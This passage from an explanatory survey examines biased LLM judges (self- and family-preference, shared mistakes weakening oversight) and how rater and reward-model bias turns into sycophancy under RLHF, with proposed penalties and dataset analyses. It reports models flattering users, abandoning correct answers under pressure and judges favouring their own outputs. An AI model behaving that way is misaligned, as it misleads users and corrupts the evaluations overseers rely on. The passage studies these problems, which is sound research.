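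Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found this bias across several models and benchmarks. In the cases they studied, the judge and the model that wrote the training data were the same model, two models from the same family, or a model and its descendant. Judges favoured the students trained on that data. Li and colleagues consider this bias harder to detect than other known biases of model judges. One likely reason is that the judge isn't one of the models being compared, and developers may not disclose which model wrote their training data.

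Developers often train a small, cheap judge on verdicts from a stronger model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that such a judge also learns to favour the stronger model's answers.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models captioned 4,500 images and then scored all the captions. The researchers put the judges' scores on a common scale so that strict and lenient judges were comparable. For each model's captions, they then calculated how many standard deviations each judge's score was from the average of the 12 judges.

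All 12 models scored their own captions above that average. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its successors' captions, scoring LLaVA-NeXT's 1.40 standard deviations above average and LLaVA-OneVision's 1.30. LLaVA-NeXT reuses a component and training data from LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on captions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other's captions, but Koyama and colleagues couldn't say why because they didn't know what data the two models were trained on.

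These figures show how unusual a judge is, not how many points it adds. If the other 11 judges agree closely about a model's captions, even a slightly higher score from the twelfth will be several standard deviations above average. With 12 judges, the measure can't exceed about 3.3, so InternVL2.5's self-preference of 3.03 is close to the maximum, but it could still correspond to a small difference in the original scores.

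Training two models on the same data can reduce how much each favours its own answers over the other's. *Beyond the Surface* trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations, and Llama's bias fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1, probably because their answers became more alike. But the test compared only these two models, and both might now favour each other's answers over those of a model with different training.

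### Models that make the same mistakes

Models can also make similar mistakes, even if they come from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this affects a judge's verdicts. Models answered 8,707 difficult questions, first as multiple choice and then in their own words. Nine judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge.

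Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a simplified version of the similarity measure, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, chance alone would make both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be, which is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave each option.

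Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%, so the judge had ranked the less accurate model higher.

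A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own could favour models like itself even if it has no separate preference for them. Suppose a judge would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. One model gives the same answers as the judge, including the mistakes, and gets a mark of 100. Another model also answers 70 correctly, but these are the 30 that the judge gets wrong and 40 of the 70 that the judge gets right. It agrees with the judge only on those 40, so it gets a mark of 40.

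An example from Koyama and colleagues shows how such an error may arise. When captioning an image, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most judges scored the caption lower than they usually did, but Gemini gave it full marks. It may have misread the image in the same way both times.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, but the models they assess are more likely to share the ones that remain, so those mistakes are harder for any judge to catch.

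These experiments concern facts and captions, and they don't show whether judges also favour answers that share their political or moral views. Wataoka and colleagues warn that a judge could promote its own ideology, but they didn't vary the stance of the answers. A suitable test would give judges with opposite views the same pairs of equally good answers, with one answer in each pair from each side. Such judges might be hard to find, because Americans in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall saw most models' answers as leaning left. Researchers could instead train copies of one model to hold opposite positions and have them judge the same answers.

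### When verdicts become training data

Model judges also select the answers that other models learn from, and sometimes a model judges its own answers. Even a mild preference for its own style can then build up through training. Suppose a model writes equally good answers, half in its usual style and half in a less familiar one. When it compares one of each, it picks the usual style 60% of the time. The developer samples answers in pairs and trains the model to write like the winners. A quarter of the pairs contain two answers in the usual style and half contain one of each, so 55% of the winners are in the usual style (25% + 0.6 × 50%).

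If the model now writes in that style 55% of the time, the next round raises the share to 60%, and ten rounds raise it to about 89%, without making the answers any better. The penalty for drifting from the base policy would slow this. Using the newly trained model as the judge in each round could speed it up, because the usual style would be even more predictable to that judge.

Evidence from real systems is less one-sided. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that self-preference grows when a model revises an answer using its own feedback, a process called self-refinement. But *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, from the University of New Hampshire, reports that using a model judge to improve search and answering systems produces gains that remain when people do the assessing. It warns that the same judge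 then grades the systems it helped to build. Once many developers do this, a high score may show only that a system suits the judge.

A judge's similarity to the model it trains also limits what that model can learn. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 datasets. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes, presumably because a teacher that shares the student's mistakes will mark them as correct. A model that judges itself has the most similar teacher possible, so it has to improve for some other reason, perhaps because checking an answer is easier than producing one.

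### Remedies for biased judges

A panel of judges from different model families can dilute each judge's preferences. Koyama and colleagues combined several models' scores into panels, weighting them to match human ratings of captions. The table shows how bias and agreement with human ratings changed as they added models. Agreement is a rank correlation multiplied by 100, measured on two sets of human ratings.

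| Judges | Self-preference | Agreement on Nebula | Agreement on Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 3.03 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| Both | 1.31 | 56.4 | 61.5 |
| Both, plus Eagle2-9B | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| The same, plus LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −0.19 | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| The same, plus DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

The panel of two was more biased than GPT-4o alone, so adding a strongly biased judge can increase bias. Koyama and colleagues recommend the panel of five because its score of 0.15 is closest to zero. They chose and scored it on the same captions, so it may do less well on new ones. The panel of three seems at least as good a choice, since it agreed with people slightly more often and costs less to run.

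The balance of a panel matters as well as its size. In *Who Judges Matters*, panels in which one judge came from the same model family as one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. The average family preference, 6.7 points, was also larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten on a snapshot of AlpacaEval, a ranking based on model judges. The preference and the gaps measure different things, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how often family preference could change a ranking.

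If models make more similar errors as they improve, the judges on a panel will share more of their mistakes, and adding judges will help less over time.

Hiding authorship is easier, since a developer only has to remove names and phrases such as "your previous answer" from the prompt. This removes the effect of labels but leaves the clues in the text. Rewriting every answer in one style removes some of those clues, but it requires running another model, which may introduce errors or give the text a style that a related judge prefers. Rewriting is also unsuitable when the judge should also assess style, as in a comparison of poems.

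Another approach splits the verdict into separate criteria. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first looked for biased judges among 20 models. Two other models, from OpenAI and Google, scored all the answers to 100 prompts, and the researchers kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose an arbitrarily designated answer when both came from other models.

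Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the designated answer 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias in the other direction, at −22.9 points.

The subtraction can't fully remove a judge's general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes these too. Either of the two outside answers could be the designated one, so a preference for, say, long answers will help the designated answer as often as it hurts it. But if the judge itself writes long answers, the same preference will nearly always favour its own. The measure therefore includes legitimate preferences that the judge would apply to anyone's answers.

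The researchers then asked four of the judges that favoured their own answers to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most criteria won the comparison. Bias fell in all four judges, by 31.5% on average, and they remained about as good at spotting answers that were clearly better. Much of the average reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have averaged about 19%.

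Asking the judges to explain their reasoning before giving a single verdict did not reduce the bias, and sometimes slightly increased it. The separate criteria may work better because a judge that favours an answer's style still has to decide which answer is more accurate. They help less when the judge is wrong about the facts, since it will then choose the wrong answer on accuracy too.

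## How a rater's preference for agreement passes into a trained model

The effect of biased votes on the trained model depends on how large a reward difference the bias creates and how strongly training optimises for reward. Shapira and colleagues derived this mathematically, following the bias from the raters' votes to the finished model's behaviour.

The study uses prompts in which the user expresses or implies a false belief. In one, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure. The share of answers that agree with the user instead of correcting them measures the model's sycophancy.

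### From votes to rewards

Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one show how raters weigh agreement against correction. For each such pair, let P be the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer. The log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), are 0 when P is 50%, 0.41 when it is 60% and 1.39 when it is 80%. The raters' overall bias on a prompt is the average:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer

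B is an average over pairs of answers that the base policy would write. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two answers' rewards. B therefore equals the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. When B is positive, the reward model gives higher rewards, on average, to answers that agree with the false belief.

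Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a typical correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the fawning one, so the average, B, is −0.09.

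B measures agreement with whoever is asking, so it can be positive for users on both sides of a dispute. A dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each side can therefore still train a reward model to give higher scores to agreement.

### From rewards to behaviour

In its standard formulation, RLHF maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible policy for a given prompt is:

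new probability of y = π(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the base policy gives it, and r(y) is its reward. The number β sets how strongly training shifts probability toward high-reward answers. Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree in the model. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user half the time, and raters choose agreement 60% of the time, so every agreeing answer has a reward 0.41 higher than every correcting one. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.41), or 1.5, and the model agrees 60% of the time. At β = 2 it agrees 69% of the time, and at β = 5, 88%.

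Shapira and colleagues express the change for any set of rewards as a covariance:

change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The indicator g is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 for one that corrects them. Cov is the covariance between g and exp(β × r) across answers sampled from the base policy. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(β × r). Suppose that in the example, at β = 1, the rewards make exp(β × r) equal to 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting ones. The covariance is then 0.125 and Z is 1.25, so agreement rises by 0.125 / 1.25 = 0.10, from 50% to 60%.

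Because g has only two values, the formula can also be written as:

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(β × r) among agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p × (1 − p) is small when the base policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. If it agrees with a false claim only 1% of the time, the same reward gap at β = 1 raises agreement to 1.5%. A base policy that rarely agrees with false claims therefore has some protection against a biased reward.

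For small β, the change is about β × p × (1 − p) × the reward gap, so the sign of B determines whether agreement rises or falls. Under stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average. In the example with the fawning answers, very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement, but at β = 1 agreement rises from 50% to 57% because training mostly drops the fawning answers and makes the more tactful agreeing ones more common.

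A few excellent corrections can have the opposite effect. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 3. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, agreement rises to 55% at β = 0.5 but falls to 15% at β = 2.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is best-of-N selection, and its effect has a similar form:

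change in agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

U is the share of the base policy's answers whose reward is no higher than the given answer's, so only the ranking of the rewards matters. As N grows, the result depends more and more on whether the highest-scoring answers agree or correct.

### What the proof assumes

These results describe an ideal case in which the reward model has unlimited comparisons and can fit each prompt separately, and the optimiser finds the best possible policy. In this case, every answer either agrees or corrects, and the base policy sometimes gives each kind.

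The link between votes and rewards also requires raters' preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which can't represent circular preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters usually prefer the second to the fourth, the fourth to the third, and the third to the second. In this case, B favours agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07.

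A large enough bias, B, still guarantees a reward gap in favour of agreement. If the true and predicted probabilities all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average, the reward gap can't be more than 0.22 below B. The gap must therefore be positive if B exceeds 0.22. When all pairs are alike, a B of 0.22 means that agreement wins about 56% of the time.

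### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the 128 answers.

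Corrective answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing answers had it on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It counts small and large reward gaps equally, so it doesn't measure how strongly the reward models favoured agreement.

Style may explain some of the gap. The instruction to support the user probably made the answers more encouraging as well as more agreeable, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. A few questions, such as one asking for the model's favourite colour, had no factual answer.

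The researchers then divided the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N selection to ordinary answers from a different model. As N increased, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the second, as the theory predicts. Part of this result follows from the method, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the gap was measured on answers that one model had been instructed to write, and it still predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers.

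That second model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF. This increase is harder to attribute to the measured gaps, because the comparison covered all the prompts, and most of them had a gap in favour of correction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI models as judges in reinforcement learning, comparing judges told to reward values such as supportiveness with judges told to reward the opposite. The resulting difference in inappropriate agreement grew with training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000.

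### The same votes can produce two different models

The formulas apply whatever the reason for the raters' bias, but the resulting model depends on who rates the answers to whose prompts. In an invented example, a question has two opposing answers, A and B. Of the people who use and rate the model, 60% hold view A and 40% hold view B. When rating, each person chooses the answer that matches their view 80% of the time. Every user reveals their view in the prompt, and the base policy gives each answer half the time.

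First, suppose that randomly chosen strangers rate the answers. A wins 56% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), whoever wrote the prompt. The reward for A is therefore 0.24 higher, and the trained model gives answer A to 56% of users at β = 1 and 62% at β = 2. It favours the majority view regardless of what the user thinks.

Now suppose users rate the answers to their own prompts. The agreeing answer wins 80% of the time, whichever view the user holds, so its reward is 1.39 higher. The odds of agreement are 4 to 1 (80%) at β = 1 and 16 to 1 (94%) at β = 2.

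The table shows how often the trained model agrees with the user.

| Who rates | Users who hold A, β = 1 | Users who hold B, β = 1 | Users who hold A, β = 2 | Users who hold B, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 56% | 44% | 62% | 38% |
| The users themselves | 80% | 80% | 94% | 94% |

A wins 56% of all votes in both cases, so checking the dataset only for a lean towards one view would not reveal the difference between them. That requires comparing each vote with the view in the prompt.

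The reward model also needs input that reveals the user's view. If users rate responses to their own prompts but phrase those prompts neutrally, the reward model can't distinguish the two groups and again learns that A wins 56% of the time. A stored profile could reveal the view even when the prompt doesn't.

Overall accuracy can fall only slightly even when the model becomes much less likely to correct users who are wrong. If A is the correct answer and β = 2, the model is right for 62% of users when strangers rate its answers and for 59% when the users themselves do. But it corrects users who wrongly believe B 62% of the time in the first case and only 6% in the second.

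Using strangers as raters helps less when the mistake is common. If A is the false view, their votes reward answers that agree with the mistaken majority, as well as answers that press the mistake on users who had the right answer. In this example, agreement with a false claim wins 20% of the time if no raters believe the claim and 80% if all of them do. The rate rises linearly between the two, so agreement becomes the favoured answer once more than half of the raters believe the claim.

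### The conjecture about who rates

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled labelling, in which people rate answers to their own prompts, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by independent raters. They expect this because an author always shares the belief expressed in the prompt, while an independent rater shares it only some of the time. They have not tested the conjecture.

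According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small number of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. But the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of the launch. The company concluded that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably made the problem worse.

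The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't report what would have happened with ratings from independent people. Existing datasets can't settle the question either, because they also differ in their prompts, instructions and annotators.

Raters may also prefer an answer that agrees with a user they know is wrong, because correcting the user seems rude. If politeness led all raters to choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, the trained model would be equally flattering whether or not the raters had written the prompts themselves.

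Both motives could operate together. Suppose that in the example, raters who share the user's view still choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and raters who don't share it choose that answer 40% of the time instead of 20%. When strangers rate, the agreeing answer then wins 64% of comparisons for users who hold A and 56% for users who hold B, so independent labelling would reduce the flattery but not remove it.

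An experiment could separate self-agreement from politeness by showing the same answers to the person who wrote each prompt, to strangers who share that person's belief and to strangers who don't. If self-agreement is the main cause, the first two groups should favour agreement and the third should favour correction. If politeness is the main cause, all three should favour agreement. Prompt writers might also favour agreement more than like-minded strangers do, perhaps because they enjoy hearing their own view confirmed. The difference could also arise because prompt writers know better what they were asking, which the researchers would have to rule out.

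If raters favour answers that match their own views, developers could recruit raters with different views or give raters the relevant facts. If raters are instead rewarding politeness, clearer instructions to reward tactful corrections would be more useful.

### Sycophancy without biased votes

A model can become more sycophantic even when its preference data favour correction. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, a language model with public training data. They took 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, objected to each answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after direct preference optimization.

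A model judge scored every answer using Shapira's measure to check whether the data rewarded agreement. Agreement appeared in only 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The increase seems to come from the models that wrote the answers. For about half of the pairs, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected one, without having a rater compare the two. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training on these pairs alone produced a 35% rate of this behaviour, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut it to 0.6%. OLMo 3 apparently learned to behave more like the large model in general, including in situations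 that the data hardly covered.

Shapira's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the reward for each prompt depends only on preferences about that prompt, whereas real models generalise from one prompt to another. Checking the votes for bias is useful, but finding none doesn't guarantee that the trained model will resist a mistaken user.

### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

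Since it is often impractical to remove bias from the votes, Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward before optimisation. On prompts where the user's claim is false, they subtract a penalty from every agreeing answer:

corrected reward = r(y) − λ × g(y)

On all other prompts the reward stays the same. The size of the penalty is:

λ = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / β)

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(β × r) among the base policy's agreeing and correcting answers. If ordinary training wouldn't increase agreement, λ is zero. In the example where users rate their own prompts, m₁ is four times m₀ at β = 1, so λ is ln 4, or 1.39. This exactly cancels the advantage of agreement and returns the share of agreeing answers to 50%.

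The penalty guarantees that the trained model agrees with false claims no more often than the base policy did. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result in KL divergence. It lowers the reward for every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the model chooses among agreeing answers or among correcting ones, and the model can keep what it learned about clarity or tone. However, the penalty doesn't remove existing sycophancy, so if the base policy agrees with half of all false claims, the trained model will still do so.

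Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation. Developers could use a single value for all false claims, but the guarantee would hold only on average, and agreement could still rise on some prompts.

The larger difficulty is detecting when an answer endorses a user's false claim. The system has to establish that the claim is false, because if it also penalises agreement with true claims, it teaches the model to contradict users who are right. Endorsement can also be hard to spot, because an answer may support a claim through selective emphasis without stating it.

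Answers that the detector misses keep their advantage, and stronger optimisation makes them more common. Suppose the detector in the example catches 70% of agreeing answers and never flags a correction. Setting λ to 1.39 then no longer guarantees a rate of 50%. The model agrees with the false claim 66% of the time at β = 1 and 85% at β = 2, compared with 80% and 94% without a penalty.

Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty without testing it, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar one. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, and subtracted its score from the reward. A chatbot then gave feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and the reward was used to pick the best of up to 32 answers. As the number of answers grew,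 the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the corrected one. Because a poem's quality isn't true or false, the experiment tested whether the penalty reduces deference, but not whether the system can identify false claims.

Researchers can also detect sycophancy by comparing a model's answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used this method in a reward with 89 separately scored criteria. They set the initial weights by having three language models rank answers according to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the weights fitted to Gemma 3's rankings rewarded it. The sycophancy weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS.

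Gaebler and colleagues then increased the penalty for sycophancy and trained each model on the highest-scoring answers. All three models became less likely to rate the same text differently depending on whether the user liked it. They also improved on written arguments, which the training had not included. Some difference remained, partly because grading errors let sycophantic answers through. The researchers chose answers from a fixed pool, so their experiment doesn't show how well the penalty would work if a model could keep searching for answers that exploit those errors.

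Penalising individual answers may do little if the answers don't look sycophantic, as with the OLMo 3 data. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that removing suspicious pairs or adjusting the reward for each answer worked no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but also makes the model learn less of everything else. They had more success identifying a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy and penalising the model when its preference for the chosen answer depended on that pattern. This kept sycophancy close to its level before preference training and preserved most of the gains on other benchmarks in models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

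## What preference data show about agreement and truth

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user objected, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. All five had been trained with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in raters' votes from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of preference pairs.

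GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more empathetic and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from these features:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α1 × φ1 + α2 × φ2 + … + α23 × φ23)))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight estimated for that feature from the votes. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the difference in reward. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it was not fitted to, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

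Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56% between two otherwise equal answers. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

Those two goals conflict only when the user is wrong, and the analysis couldn't isolate such cases. It combined the user's "beliefs, biases, and preferences" in one feature, so an answer that respected a user's taste in films counted the same as one that endorsed a false claim. GPT-4 didn't label whether the user's belief was true. Holding truthfulness constant helps only to the extent that GPT-4 detected the errors.

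### Raters faced with a mistaken user

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. A model wrote 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored as most convincing.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored sycophantic answers above bare corrections 95% of the time. That figure is a poor measure of how much the model favours truth, because only the sycophantic answers gave reasons. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. But for the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

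Five crowdworkers then compared each pair, choosing between the sycophantic answer and the explained correction without access to the internet. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so a wish to hear their own words confirmed can't explain their errors. They may have shared the misconception or found the false answer persuasive. The votes don't show which, because the researchers didn't ask the workers what they believed.

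The researchers also tested how the reward model would affect a model's answers. For each of the hardest misconceptions, they sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic and kept the one with the highest reward. Claude 2's reward model selected a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward that always prefers the truth. So for about half of the misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

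Results for ordinary answers were mixed. Selecting answers with the same reward model made them less likely to follow a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the language model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards the user's opinion.

### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

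Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to the votes in 2026, using a language model (Gemini 3 Flash in the main analysis) to assess whether the user's claim is valid and then score the answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The method flags inappropriate agreement when an answer doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting. Suppose a user asks how vaccines cause autism. An answer that mentions various theories and calls the science complex would count as inappropriate agreement, even though it never states that vaccines cause autism.

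The grader matched the majority verdict of three people on 275 of 299 test answers. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged an answer that most of the people thought acceptable, so it probably overstates how common inappropriate agreement is.

The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The table shows how often the rater's preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative. The gap is the first column minus the third. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out pairs whose answers were equally agreeable.

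| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable answer's share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Two other graders also found a positive gap in every dataset, between 7 and 10 points in the first two and between 1.5 and 3.4 in Community Alignment. But when judging individual pairs in a sample from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable only 54% to 61% of the time. The overall gaps are therefore more reliable than any single label.

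Much of this agreement was warranted. On valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Raters in all three datasets also tended to reject answers that challenged a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the votes weaken the simple theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

The datasets differ most on invalid claims about morality and other people, for example when a tenant wants to punish a negligent landlord with fake reviews. The gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

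Chance could account for the two small figures. The researchers report a gap for any category with more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error would be about 14 points. Chatbot Arena's 23.4-point gap would be clearly above zero even then. But some of that gap may reflect raters' preference for tact, because a gentle correction scores as more agreeable than a harsh one.

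Counting only inappropriate agreement avoids this problem, and the gaps shrink to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The gaps look negligible partly because both answers received the same verdict in 80% to 87% of pairs. When exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The amplification theory depends on such pairs. If raters chose the agreeing answer 58% of the time in every pair, a model that initially agreed with half of false claims would agree with 58% of them at β = 1 and 83% at β = 5.

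These percentages don't show that agreement won the votes. In Chatbot Arena, two different models usually wrote the answers, and the answer that agreed may have been better in other ways. The grader was strict, so some of the flagged answers were probably acceptable. Sharma's estimate for HH-RLHF did control for other features, and its upper limit of 56% is close to the 58% here, though it covers agreement with both true and false beliefs.

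In Community Alignment, the average preference for agreement was small, but among American raters it was stronger for invalid factual claims (a gap of 10.1 points) than for valid ones (3.4 points). That result comes from 375 pairs, which represent only 125 decisions, because raters chose among four answers at a time and each choice yields three pairs.

### Grading rules that reward agreement

The rules that model judges grade by can introduce a preference for agreement. In a training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, judges that rewarded values such as supportiveness produced three points more inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps than judges that rewarded the opposite. To bring out this effect, the researchers took 3,602 values from a catalogue based on real conversations with AI and used a language model to find 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers.

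Claude Opus wrote the grading rules from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy, but it still defined several values in terms of agreement. The rules for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate" the user's views, and those for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, separately under each set of rules. The models trained for the 20 values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, 2 points more than a model trained with a neutral judge (37.9%) and 3 points more than those trained for the opposite values (36.9%). Supportiveness differed most from its opposite, by 6.0 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

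The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction to a judge can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial training. The effect is small given that the rules come so close to prescribing agreement, possibly because the training prompts came from ordinary conversations, many of which contain no false claim for a model to agree with.

### Who wrote the prompts and who rated the answers

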